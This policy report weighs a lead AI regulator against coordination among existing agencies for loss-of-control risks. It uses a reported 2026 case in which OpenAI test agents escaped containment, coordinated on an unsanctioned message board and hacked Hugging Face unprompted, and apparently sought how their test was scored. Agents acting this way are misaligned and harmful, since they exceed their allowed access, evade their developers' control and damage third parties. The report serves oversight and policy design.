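# Who should own AI risks that cross government departments: a lead agency or coordination between agencies

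## What it means for a government body to own a risk

Governments divide their work by subject. A health ministry handles medicines, a financial regulator handles banks, and each now also deals with the AI used in its sector. Some AI risks do not fit this division. The clearest example is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily stop or correct them. Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, escapes from a company's test and gets into the computers of a bank or a hospital. The fault would lie in how the company built and supervised the agent, and neither the bank's regulator nor the hospital's oversees that.

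In risk management, the owner of a risk is whoever must answer for it. For a government, that means a public body with the powers, staff and money to act on the risk. If there is no such body, the risk has no owner. People debating whether one lead agency or several coordinated agencies should own the AI risks that cross departments can easily misunderstand each other, because "responsible for AI" can mean anything from writing a strategy to sending in inspectors.

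### Five jobs

Ownership is easier to judge as a set of jobs:

- **Detect** the danger, through inspection, monitoring or reports that companies must file.
- **Assess** it: work out what happened or could happen, how likely it is and how bad.
- **Set rules** for the people who create the danger.
- **Stop or punish**: halt a dangerous activity and penalise those who break the rules.
- **Respond** to an incident under way, by containing the damage and helping those it hits.

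Camacho and Glicksman (2019) use this kind of breakdown in *The Functions of Overlapping Pollution Control Federalism*, arguing that descriptions of who controls pollution in the United States have neglected the functions each authority performs. The distinction matters for AI risks too, because whether overlap helps or harms depends on which function the agencies share. Two agencies that both watch for a danger may catch more of it, but if both write rules for it, they may contradict each other.

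To do any of the jobs, an owner also needs legal power, staff who understand the technology, money, and someone to answer to. It cannot give itself legal power. US federal agencies, for example, get their authority from Congress, as a primer in Lawfare explains. Funding varies widely. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs on roughly $10 million a year and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on about $88 million. The owner must also answer to someone, such as a minister, a legislature or a court, who can ask why a job wasn't done and act on the answer.

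### How a risk becomes an orphan

Sometimes no government body has the mandate to handle a risk. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen named this gap "underlap" in a 2007 article, *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law*, and used "overlap" for cases where the law gives several agencies authority over the same matter. In the United States, AI models that a company uses internally before release are an example of underlap. CNAS reports that no government body oversees these models' capabilities, although in early 2026 they were about two months ahead of publicly available ones.

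In other cases, several bodies each own part of a risk. A single hack by an AI agent might concern the FBI as a crime, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as a deceptive business practice and a state attorney general as a harm to consumers, with none of them responsible for the whole. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, whose work Jotwell reviews, treat such fragmented and overlapping delegations as a general problem that administrative law has neglected by studying one agency at a time. Fragmentation may also be deliberate. The same review mentions models in which Congress gains strategically from giving agencies redundant powers. Gersen returned to shared jurisdiction in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (2014), which examines it in the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010.

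Overlap and underlap both concern who may act, but a risk can also be an orphan because the body with the mandate lacks the powers to carry it out. CNAS calls CAISI the US government's primary hub for technical expertise on advanced AI, but expertise alone does not let an agency compel a company to open its records. This kind of orphan is probably the hardest to spot, since an organisation chart will show a body responsible for the risk.

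### The Hugging Face incident, job by job

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its AI models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards off, inside a test environment that it believed was cut off from the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. The damage was modest, but *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out an attack from start to finish against its developer's intentions. That makes it a good test of who owns the risk of losing control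 of AI.

**Detection.** Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who the attacker was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, according to Covino and colleagues, and named its own models as the attacker on 21 July. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

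No public body detected anything, and it is hard to see how one could have. Federal law does not require companies to report on internal models or incidents involving them. In California, SB 53 requires large developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. An official from the emergency office told state legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

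Developers must send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. California had therefore chosen a body to receive warnings about internal models, but OpenAI had no duty to tell it about the best-known failure of one. The gap may have delayed a response, because OpenAI's own report, which CyberScoop covered, traces the behaviour behind the breach to more than two months before it. An outside inspector might not have understood the signs, however, since OpenAI had far better access and did not prevent the attack.

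**Assessment.** The most detailed independent account came from private researchers. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They learned things the first reports had missed. For example, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, whereas early accounts said they were stealing the answers.

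However, OpenAI set the terms. It chose the dates to be covered and could redact any non-public information, and its own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. METR took no payment and stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also wrote that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that knowing this affected judgment calls in the drafting. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

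Two experts quoted by Common Dreams concluded that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. In Congress, the leaders of a House subcommittee requested a briefing in a letter dated 31 July (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Mission Local reports that lawmakers' demands for key records had achieved little.

State attorneys general, the chief law officers of the US states, had a better tool, the subpoena. Alabama's issued one in late August, according to MLex (2026), and California's served one on 30 September. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had disclosed 27 to the public. If the allegation is correct,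 the state's investigation roughly tripled the known number of incidents, though the count depends on what one calls an incident.

Nobody at the federal level had set rules for AI incidents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found in September that Congress had passed no law on what counts as an AI incident, how companies should report one or who should investigate. The White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but the final text it showed to companies in August contained no process for reporting incidents to the public. Several bills in Congress would cover some of what is missing.

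California had written rules, but they did not cover the incident. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the incident, which is plausible given the audits but impossible to check. The EU had gone further with its AI Act, which obliges providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

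Hugging Face stopped the attack, but punishment has fallen to whichever official could find a usable law. The obvious one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, but it fits badly because prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, as saying, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge." The attorney Elimu Kajunju sees more room for a charge, and argues that only the first company to suffer such an escape could plead ignorance, because after several of them everyone in the industry knows what the agents can do. That argument gets stronger with each incident, so it is weakest for this one. Some of Johnson's other interviewees pointed to the FTC, which could treat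 such hacks as an unfair or deceptive practice.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit relies on general laws that predate frontier AI: a ban on unfair business practices, with penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and public nuisance law. Under SB 53, the attorney general can enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But a company does not breach SB 53's reporting duty by failing to report an incident that falls outside the law's definition.

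Bonta's most important demand is probably a court order making OpenAI change its practices. If a judge grants it, California will have something like a safety rule for frontier AI, though it will apply to only one company and come after the Hugging Face hack. An OpenAI spokesperson complained in the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. MLex also notes that some observers see a mismatch between consumer protection law and internal tests of products that nobody has bought.

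The European Commission has powers designed for such cases, but by early December it had not used them against OpenAI or Anthropic. In October it sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The case is complicated because the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack, and because the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but some legal experts doubt that the law covers them.

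**Response.** Private companies also handled most of the response. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, patched its systems and did its own forensic work. Safety filters on leading commercial AI models made some of the forensic work harder by blocking the company's attempts to analyse the attack, so its staff had to run an openly available model on their own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the strictest filters. A public body in charge of the response might have arranged that access on the first day.

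The government's response is less clear. The FBI declined to comment, so it may have done more than is publicly known (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). A White House official said the president's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation (Reuters, 2026, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*).

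### Five candidate owners

Proposals for filling these gaps fall into five types, which can be combined. For instance, a government could keep a central list of risks and give a regulator responsibility for enforcement. Most of the examples below are existing bodies, and some would need new duties or powers before they could own the risk of loss of control.

| Candidate owner | How it would hold the risk | Example |
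|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI regulator | One body makes and enforces rules for AI | The EU's AI Office (existing) |
| Existing regulators with a coordinating body | Each regulator keeps its powers, and a forum joins up their work | The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (existing) |
| AI safety institute with a wider mandate | The government's own testers gain duties beyond research and evaluation | AISI or CAISI (existing; the wider mandate is a proposal) |
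| National security agency | A security body treats loss of control as a threat to the state | The US National Security Agency, which opened an AI Security Center in 2023 (ownership of loss of control would be new) |
| Centre of government | A central office lists the risks, assigns each one and checks on the result | The UK's National Risk Register (existing) |

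## The case for a dedicated AI regulator

Supporters of a dedicated AI regulator argue that sectoral regulators get involved too late. These regulators deal with an AI system only once somebody wants to use it in their field, but OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. To be responsible for that kind of risk, a public body has to oversee AI companies while they are building their models.

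A single regulator would also be easier to hold to account. After the hack, several federal and state bodies each took up part of the matter, and each could fairly treat the rest as another body's responsibility. If a law had named one regulator, Congress would have known which agency to summon.

Few people understand frontier models, and if a dozen agencies each hired two or three of them, none would have a team able to test a model thoroughly. Pooling them in one regulator is practical because there are few companies to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, and suggests that at this scale a government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors starting from scratch.

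But experts without legal powers depend on AI companies' goodwill. Baird (2026) notes in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), builds consensus standards and is "not a regulatory entity". The US government has nonetheless begun to decide when some models come out. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the Trump administration cleared the model for a broad launch in July.

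That is close to a licensing system, but without published tests or a right of appeal. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from the office of Sen. Gillibrand, senators told the administration that its voluntary review left many questions open and that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework". This argument may be the most likely to persuade companies, since they already face the delays and would gain rules they could rely on.

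### From algorithms to frontier models

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a US federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. The agency would have sorted algorithms by design, complexity and potential for harm, kept dangerous ones off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective, and restricted how people could use them. Tutt thought criminal law and lawsuits would be inadequate for regulating algorithms.

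The comparison with drugs is weaker now than it was in 2017, because a general-purpose model isn't built for a particular use. The FDA knows what to test for because a drug company asks for approval to treat a particular disease, whereas a regulator of general-purpose models has to decide which dangers to look for.

In April 2024 four US senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed a narrower list of risks, covering AI help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. The list was limited to what people might do with a model and left out loss of control. The senators were also unsure who should oversee these risks, and their framework listed four options: a new interagency coordinating body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. They had settled on Commerce by December 2024, when their bill, S.5616, was introduced in Congress to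 create an AI Safety Review Office there. The bill also urged that new requirements not keep new companies out of the market. It lapsed a few weeks later, when that Congress ended.

Other proposals have been much broader. In *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) found more than 20 papers, books, essays and bills that propose or analyse a new US agency for AI and technology, with a focus on competition, privacy, and transparency and safety. People who want an AI regulator may therefore have quite different bodies in mind. A regulator that also had to deal with app stores and personal data would have much less time to work on the risk of losing control of AI systems.

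### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three main plans for regulating frontier AI. The table is based on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three plans would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
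|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Does release need approval? | No | Yes | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
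| Who can halt a model | The Commerce Secretary | The government | The Commerce Secretary |

**FRONTIER.** Trahan introduced the first version with the Republican Jay Obernolte on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how that version would work. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules and receive incident reports. The duties would grow with the size of the company:

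- Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it deploys it, and report critical safety incidents.
- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risks from its models, including those it uses only internally.
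- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verification organisation, a private firm with a government licence, and let it see unredacted records at any time.

If the verifiers concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use, provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. Each renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

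The July version would also have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers in this area. Trahan dropped that provision in November, when she published a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking. The bill is the least prescriptive of the three plans because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A company would mostly have to follow its own framework and let others check it.

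Schiff introduced the MONITOR bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It comes closest to Tutt's idea because companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff compares AI to social media, which Congress left to regulate itself, and calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

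The effect of an approval rule depends on what happens when the regulator runs late. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a different framework, in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without the evaluation, so the rule would be only as effective as CAISI's staffing allowed. If companies instead need approval before release, an overstretched regulator delays safe models along with dangerous ones and may soon lose political support.

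The SAFE draft goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs argues that "No industry gets to police itself". Maloy, a Republican, makes the milder case that companies should have clear rules and "an outside set of eyes".

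FRONTIER and SAFE give the power to halt a model to the Commerce Secretary, a politician with many other duties, whom the specialists would advise. Accountability would be clear because there is one person to blame, but a cabinet member would then own the risk, and the new regulator would own it only in part.

All of these plans would have to start again in January 2027, when the current Congress ends and its unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress.

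Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would also outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to the magazine Reason. The department would have its own secretary in the cabinet, whereas FRONTIER's under secretary would answer to the Commerce Secretary. But the bill would already settle the largest question, whether companies may build such systems, so much of the department's work would be enforcing the ban. The model therefore offers little to someone who wants a strong regulator without a ban, though it does show that a regulator could sit outside Commerce.

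### Would the bills have covered the Hugging Face hack?

FRONTIER's July version would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident. The summary classifies loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is killed or injured, whereas California's law requires a death or injury. The exception for events within a designed evaluation seems to apply only to models that deceive their developers.

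Stopping the agents would have been harder. The Commerce Secretary could act only against an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The damage at Hugging Face was modest, so the Secretary would have had to show that the same models could foreseeably do far worse, and then defend that view at a hearing against a company that knew much more about the models.

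An approval rule like MONITOR's would have come too late, since nobody had released the agents yet. SAFE's evaluators would have been on site, but the agents escaped during a test of their hacking abilities, the kind of test evaluators would want to see. An evaluator who examined only the model could have approved the test and missed the weak containment. A regulator therefore needs both the right to test models and rules for how companies contain them during tests.

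### Britain's ten gaps

The UK has a stronger team of government testers than the United States but even less AI law. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, finds that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The government's testing team, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models with the companies' consent and "is not a regulator", the committee writes. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release or hear about incidents, or that anything will happen when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

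The committee lists ten gaps. They fit the jobs of a risk owner quite well:

| Job | Gaps the committee found |
|---|---|
| Detect | No legal power to get access to models; no duty to report incidents; too little protection for whistleblowers |
| Assess | No independent check on companies' safety claims; no duty to produce evidence of safety before release |
| Set rules | No definition of acceptable harm; weak controls on training, internal use and containment; weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
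| Stop or punish | No power to restrict or halt a model; poor arrangements for liability and redress |

None of the ten covers responding to an ongoing incident. The third item under rules concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A power to halt such a model is of little use after its release.

Filling most of the gaps on the list would require powers that somebody must hold, so the list supports the case for a regulator. It is weaker evidence on whether that regulator should be a new body. The committee wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that AISI's work has relied on. That is a reason to give the power to compel and punish to another body, because a company may speak less freely to testers who can fine it. But a separate regulator would need its own experts to understand AISI's findings, so Britain would be splitting the scarce talent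 that a single body is meant to bring together.

The committee suggests that five approaches may be necessary: targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It does not think any one approach is enough, and it asks the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would work together. By convention, the government has two months to reply to a select committee, so its reply is due by mid-January 2027.

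Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading AI models, and the committee describes them as beyond the UK's jurisdiction. This would limit a British regulator much more than an American one. Britain could keep a model off its own market, but it would have little power to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. A national regulator is therefore most useful against dangers that arise before release when the developers are in its own country.

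### What happens to sector knowledge

Critics of a single regulator worry that it would know AI but little about the fields where AI is used. Whether an AI system that reads scans is safe depends on the patients, the radiologists and what happens after a mistake, and a health regulator understands those things far better than a specialist in language models. Moving this oversight to a new agency would lose knowledge that took decades to build. Lenhart and Ramzanali say it is unsettled which industries a new digital regulator should cover and how to handle its overlaps with the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission and NIST.

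The usual reply is to divide the work by stage, so that the new body oversees the companies that build the most capable models and the sectoral regulators still oversee the people who use them. FRONTIER's July version took this approach. Its computing threshold would have put most AI systems outside the regulator's authority, and its clause on state law did not affect the rules for deployers and users. The objection is much weaker against a regulator this narrow, because health and banking regulators have no knowledge of frontier training to lose.

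The line between building and using a model is not always clear. A company that substantially modifies a frontier model can count as its developer under FRONTIER. If a bank did that, it would answer to two regulators for one system, and they might disagree about whether the system was safe to use. They would need a procedure for settling such disagreements, so even a dedicated regulator needs some coordination.

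### How long a new body takes

A new regulator may start work too late to address near-term dangers. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest weakness. FRONTIER's July version set a more ambitious and perhaps less realistic timetable, giving the Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, on safety frameworks, on the licensing of verifiers, and on which changes to a model or framework are significant. The bill's summary introduces this official in a list of definitions, and none of its nine sections covers the office's staff or budget. A post on the forum LessWrong makes this complaint in its title, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*.

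Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later, partly with staff from existing agencies. An AI regulator could start in the same way, from CAISI. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes another House draft from 2026 that would have taken CAISI out of NIST, put it in charge of the private verifiers and authorised $100 million a year for it, about ten times its current funding. The money would let CAISI compete for experts, though building up expertise would still take time.

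SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, while the rest of the system was still being set up. The executive branch can also act faster than any statute. For example, a White House task force, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The delay in setting up a regulator is therefore a good argument against waiting for it before doing anything else, but a weaker argument against creating one, because a government that puts off the decision for a year will face the same delay a year later.

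### Fixing the form too early

Baird, who was CEO of the Markle Foundation and then a senior adviser to the US commerce secretary, thinks that Congress is not ready to design a regulator. She wants it to set up a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, developers, public interest groups and independent experts, which would make a first report within six months. The commission would ask:

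- what the federal government's role is, and which capabilities it has or urgently needs;
- what developers and deployers are responsible for, and how to enforce it;
- how companies, agencies and allies should share information;
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China.

Baird takes her precedents from national security. After the attacks of September 11, a Markle task force spent six months on a blueprint for sharing intelligence, and agencies began to act on it while the official 9/11 Commission was still working. The example shows that outside experts can produce a useful plan quickly and that the official route can be slow. Baird writes that the commission took another 20 months to absorb the task force's ideas before they became law. If the new Congress set up an AI commission in January 2027, its first report would come in about July, and legislation would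 come later still.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), aimed to give Congress empirical data before it decided how to regulate AI. The Energy Department would have evaluated advanced systems and recommended a permanent form of federal oversight within 360 days. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary from MIRI, a research institute that works on catastrophic risk from AI, notes that the options included licensing, a new agency and even nationalisation. Congress would probably have had the recommendation by the end of 2026 if it had passed the bill in 2025. Studying the problem first was sensible then, but the drawbacks of waiting grow with every further year of study.

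Baird would have Congress require embedded independent reviewers and a government safety review right away, without waiting for the commission. This is close to what SAFE's sponsors propose. The permanent structure is still in dispute. A law could leave much of that open, for example by setting an expiry date for the agency's powers or letting the agency adjust who falls under the rules. FRONTIER's July version would have allowed the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds for coverage. The choice of which department houses the regulator is much harder to undo, because staff, budgets and congressional committees are soon organized around it.

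Some open questions are legal. Lenhart and Ramzanali ask whether a commission or a single director would work better, given recent and expected changes in how US courts treat agencies. When they wrote, in March 2026, litigants were challenging the 1935 precedent that lets Congress protect commissioners from dismissal by the president. Without that protection, a commission loses much of its advantage in independence. Courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and they want clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic importance. A new regulator therefore could not safely rely on a vague instruction to keep AI safe, and the statute would probably have to state explicitly any power to limit the growth of models' capabilities, as the SAFE draft does.

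How to fund the regulator is also unsettled. Congress can cut an annual budget whenever it dislikes a decision, so Lenhart and Ramzanali point to the fees that drug companies pay to the FDA and the money that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws from the Federal Reserve as alternatives. Fees would spare taxpayers the cost and rise with the industry. But the FDA collects fees from many companies, while an AI regulator funded this way would get most of its money from roughly five frontier labs. Its budget would shrink noticeably if one of them left the country or stopped building large models.

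## The case for existing regulators joined by a coordinating body

An AI regulator that watched only a handful of frontier labs would leave most uses of AI to the bodies that already oversee banks, hospitals and broadcasters. Some people would rely on those bodies and create no new regulator. They argue that most harm happens where people use AI, for example when a lender turns down the wrong applicants or a hospital's software misses a tumour. Regulators in those fields know them well and can demand records, order changes and issue fines without waiting for a new agency to open.

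Agencies also commonly share responsibility for a subject. According to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, the average US law gives authority to almost three executive agencies, and agencies start most of their joint policymaking without an order from Congress or the president. Many EU countries have likewise divided enforcement of the AI Act among existing authorities.

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives three reasons why merging agencies seldom solves the problem. First, Congress rarely agrees to mergers, because committees, officials and interest groups defend the existing arrangement. In 2010, for example, Congress rejected proposals to merge the two main regulators of US securities and derivatives markets. Second, presidents cannot reorganise the government on a large scale without Congress. Third, a merger may only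 move disputes inside a single department. The Department of Homeland Security took in the work of more than forty agencies after the attacks of September 11, but disputes over who investigates drug trafficking continued, and government auditors found that these disputes could endanger officers.

These arguments are weak against a small regulator for frontier developers, which could start without any mergers. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, treats the choice between combining decisions and splitting them up as one that governments will always face. The answer can differ from one part of AI policy to another.

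### How far existing law goes

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a chapter of policy advice for Congress, says lawmakers should address AI risks where existing laws "are demonstrated to come up short". This is a useful test, and loss of control now meets it because existing law covered so little of the Hugging Face hack. The chapter calls fears of an "AI apocalypse" highly speculative. The hack did modest damage and cannot settle whether those fears are justified, but it showed that the law had already failed on a much smaller problem.

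The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants few new rules. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published in November, its analyst Londono (2026) argued that many members of the incoming Congress want heavy-handed regulation but will have to get it past a president who prefers light regulation. Londono sees a chance to pass modest rules that address "core concerns" and leave companies free to innovate. That would leave most harms to existing law. In the Washington Examiner, Londono adds that more powerful models will inevitably bring more risk, so a government that tightens the rules at every advance will end up with ever harsher ones.

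The general advice in the Cato Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* is to support beneficial innovation and "respond to harm". This works well for harms that a court or regulator can put right. For example, a lender that wrongly refuses someone a loan can reconsider the application and pay compensation. Waiting to respond works badly for very large or irreversible harms, which are the harms that worry people most about loss of control. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely such harms are.

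Even Cato wants some change to the law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, says that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. But a federal law that blocked the states and added little itself would leave fewer public bodies with power over a frontier developer than there are now.

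A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 had some of the same features. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would have written existing federal programmes into law, taken an "all-hands-on-deck" approach to AI governance and allowed the federal government to override state AI laws for three years. A statutory programme is harder for a later administration to close, but it has no additional power over companies unless the statute grants it. Writing a voluntary testing programme into law would not by itself make testing mandatory.

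### What coordination can compel

Freeman and Rossi sort the tools for coordinating agencies into four groups: consultation, agreements between agencies, joint policymaking and direction by the president. These tools differ greatly in what they can require an agency to do.

In each row of this table, one agency makes the decision and the law gives others a say, ranging from optional consultation to a veto.

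| What the deciding agency must do | US example | How far it is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but it may consult | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may ask other agencies about a new pesticide | Not at all |
| Consult | Federal agencies must consult the wildlife services about major actions that could threaten protected species | It can formally reject the advice, but risks penalties and defeat in court |
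| Reply in public | EPA must publish comments from the agriculture and health secretaries on its pesticide rules, with its answers | It must give reasons that a court can examine |
| Follow the advice unless that would conflict with the law | The federal energy regulator must do this when it licenses hydropower dams | It must publish findings to justify a refusal |
| Get another agency's consent | The Interior Secretary needs EPA's consent to rules on coal-mining waste | The other agency has a veto |

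**Agreements between agencies** are usually memoranda of understanding, which can divide up work, set deadlines and arrange the exchange of data. In June 2026, four Australian regulators signed one to formalise their forum on digital platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital platform regulators forum's adopted memorandum of understanding*. Courts generally cannot enforce these agreements, even though they look like contracts, and an unhappy agency can block one by refusing to cooperate.

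Freeman and Rossi show how this can go wrong, using the example of permits for power lines across federal land. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by long delays, told the Energy Department to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006 with that department in the lead, but this made little difference for several years, and applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. A second agreement, with deadlines, a single set of records and different lead agencies, followed in 2009 after months of negotiation.

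**Joint rule-making** binds companies as well as agencies. Two or more agencies write one set of rules, consult the public on it and must repeat the process to change it. The best-known example is the car standards that EPA and the highway safety agency issued in 2010. Carmakers had faced the prospect of three sets of rules, two federal and one Californian. The agencies agreed on one national programme, equivalent to an average of 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016, and California accepted it. The agencies had to work around differences in their powers. For example, the highway agency could let a manufacturer pay fines instead of meeting the standard, but EPA could not, so the two agencies designed an easier route for small manufacturers.

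In 2010, however, agencies issued only 139 joint rules, or 3.9% of all federal rules. Joint rules take a lot of staff time, and each agency must already have legal authority over its part of the rule.

**The president** can order executive agencies to work together, set deadlines and put a White House office in charge. The budget office reviews major draft rules and circulates them to other agencies. When executive agencies disagree about the law, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can give a binding opinion. Independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission were exempt from the review of individual rules when Freeman and Rossi wrote, but President Trump extended it to them in February 2025. White House advisers often have no legal authority over agencies, but officials who ignore someone close to the president take a political risk.

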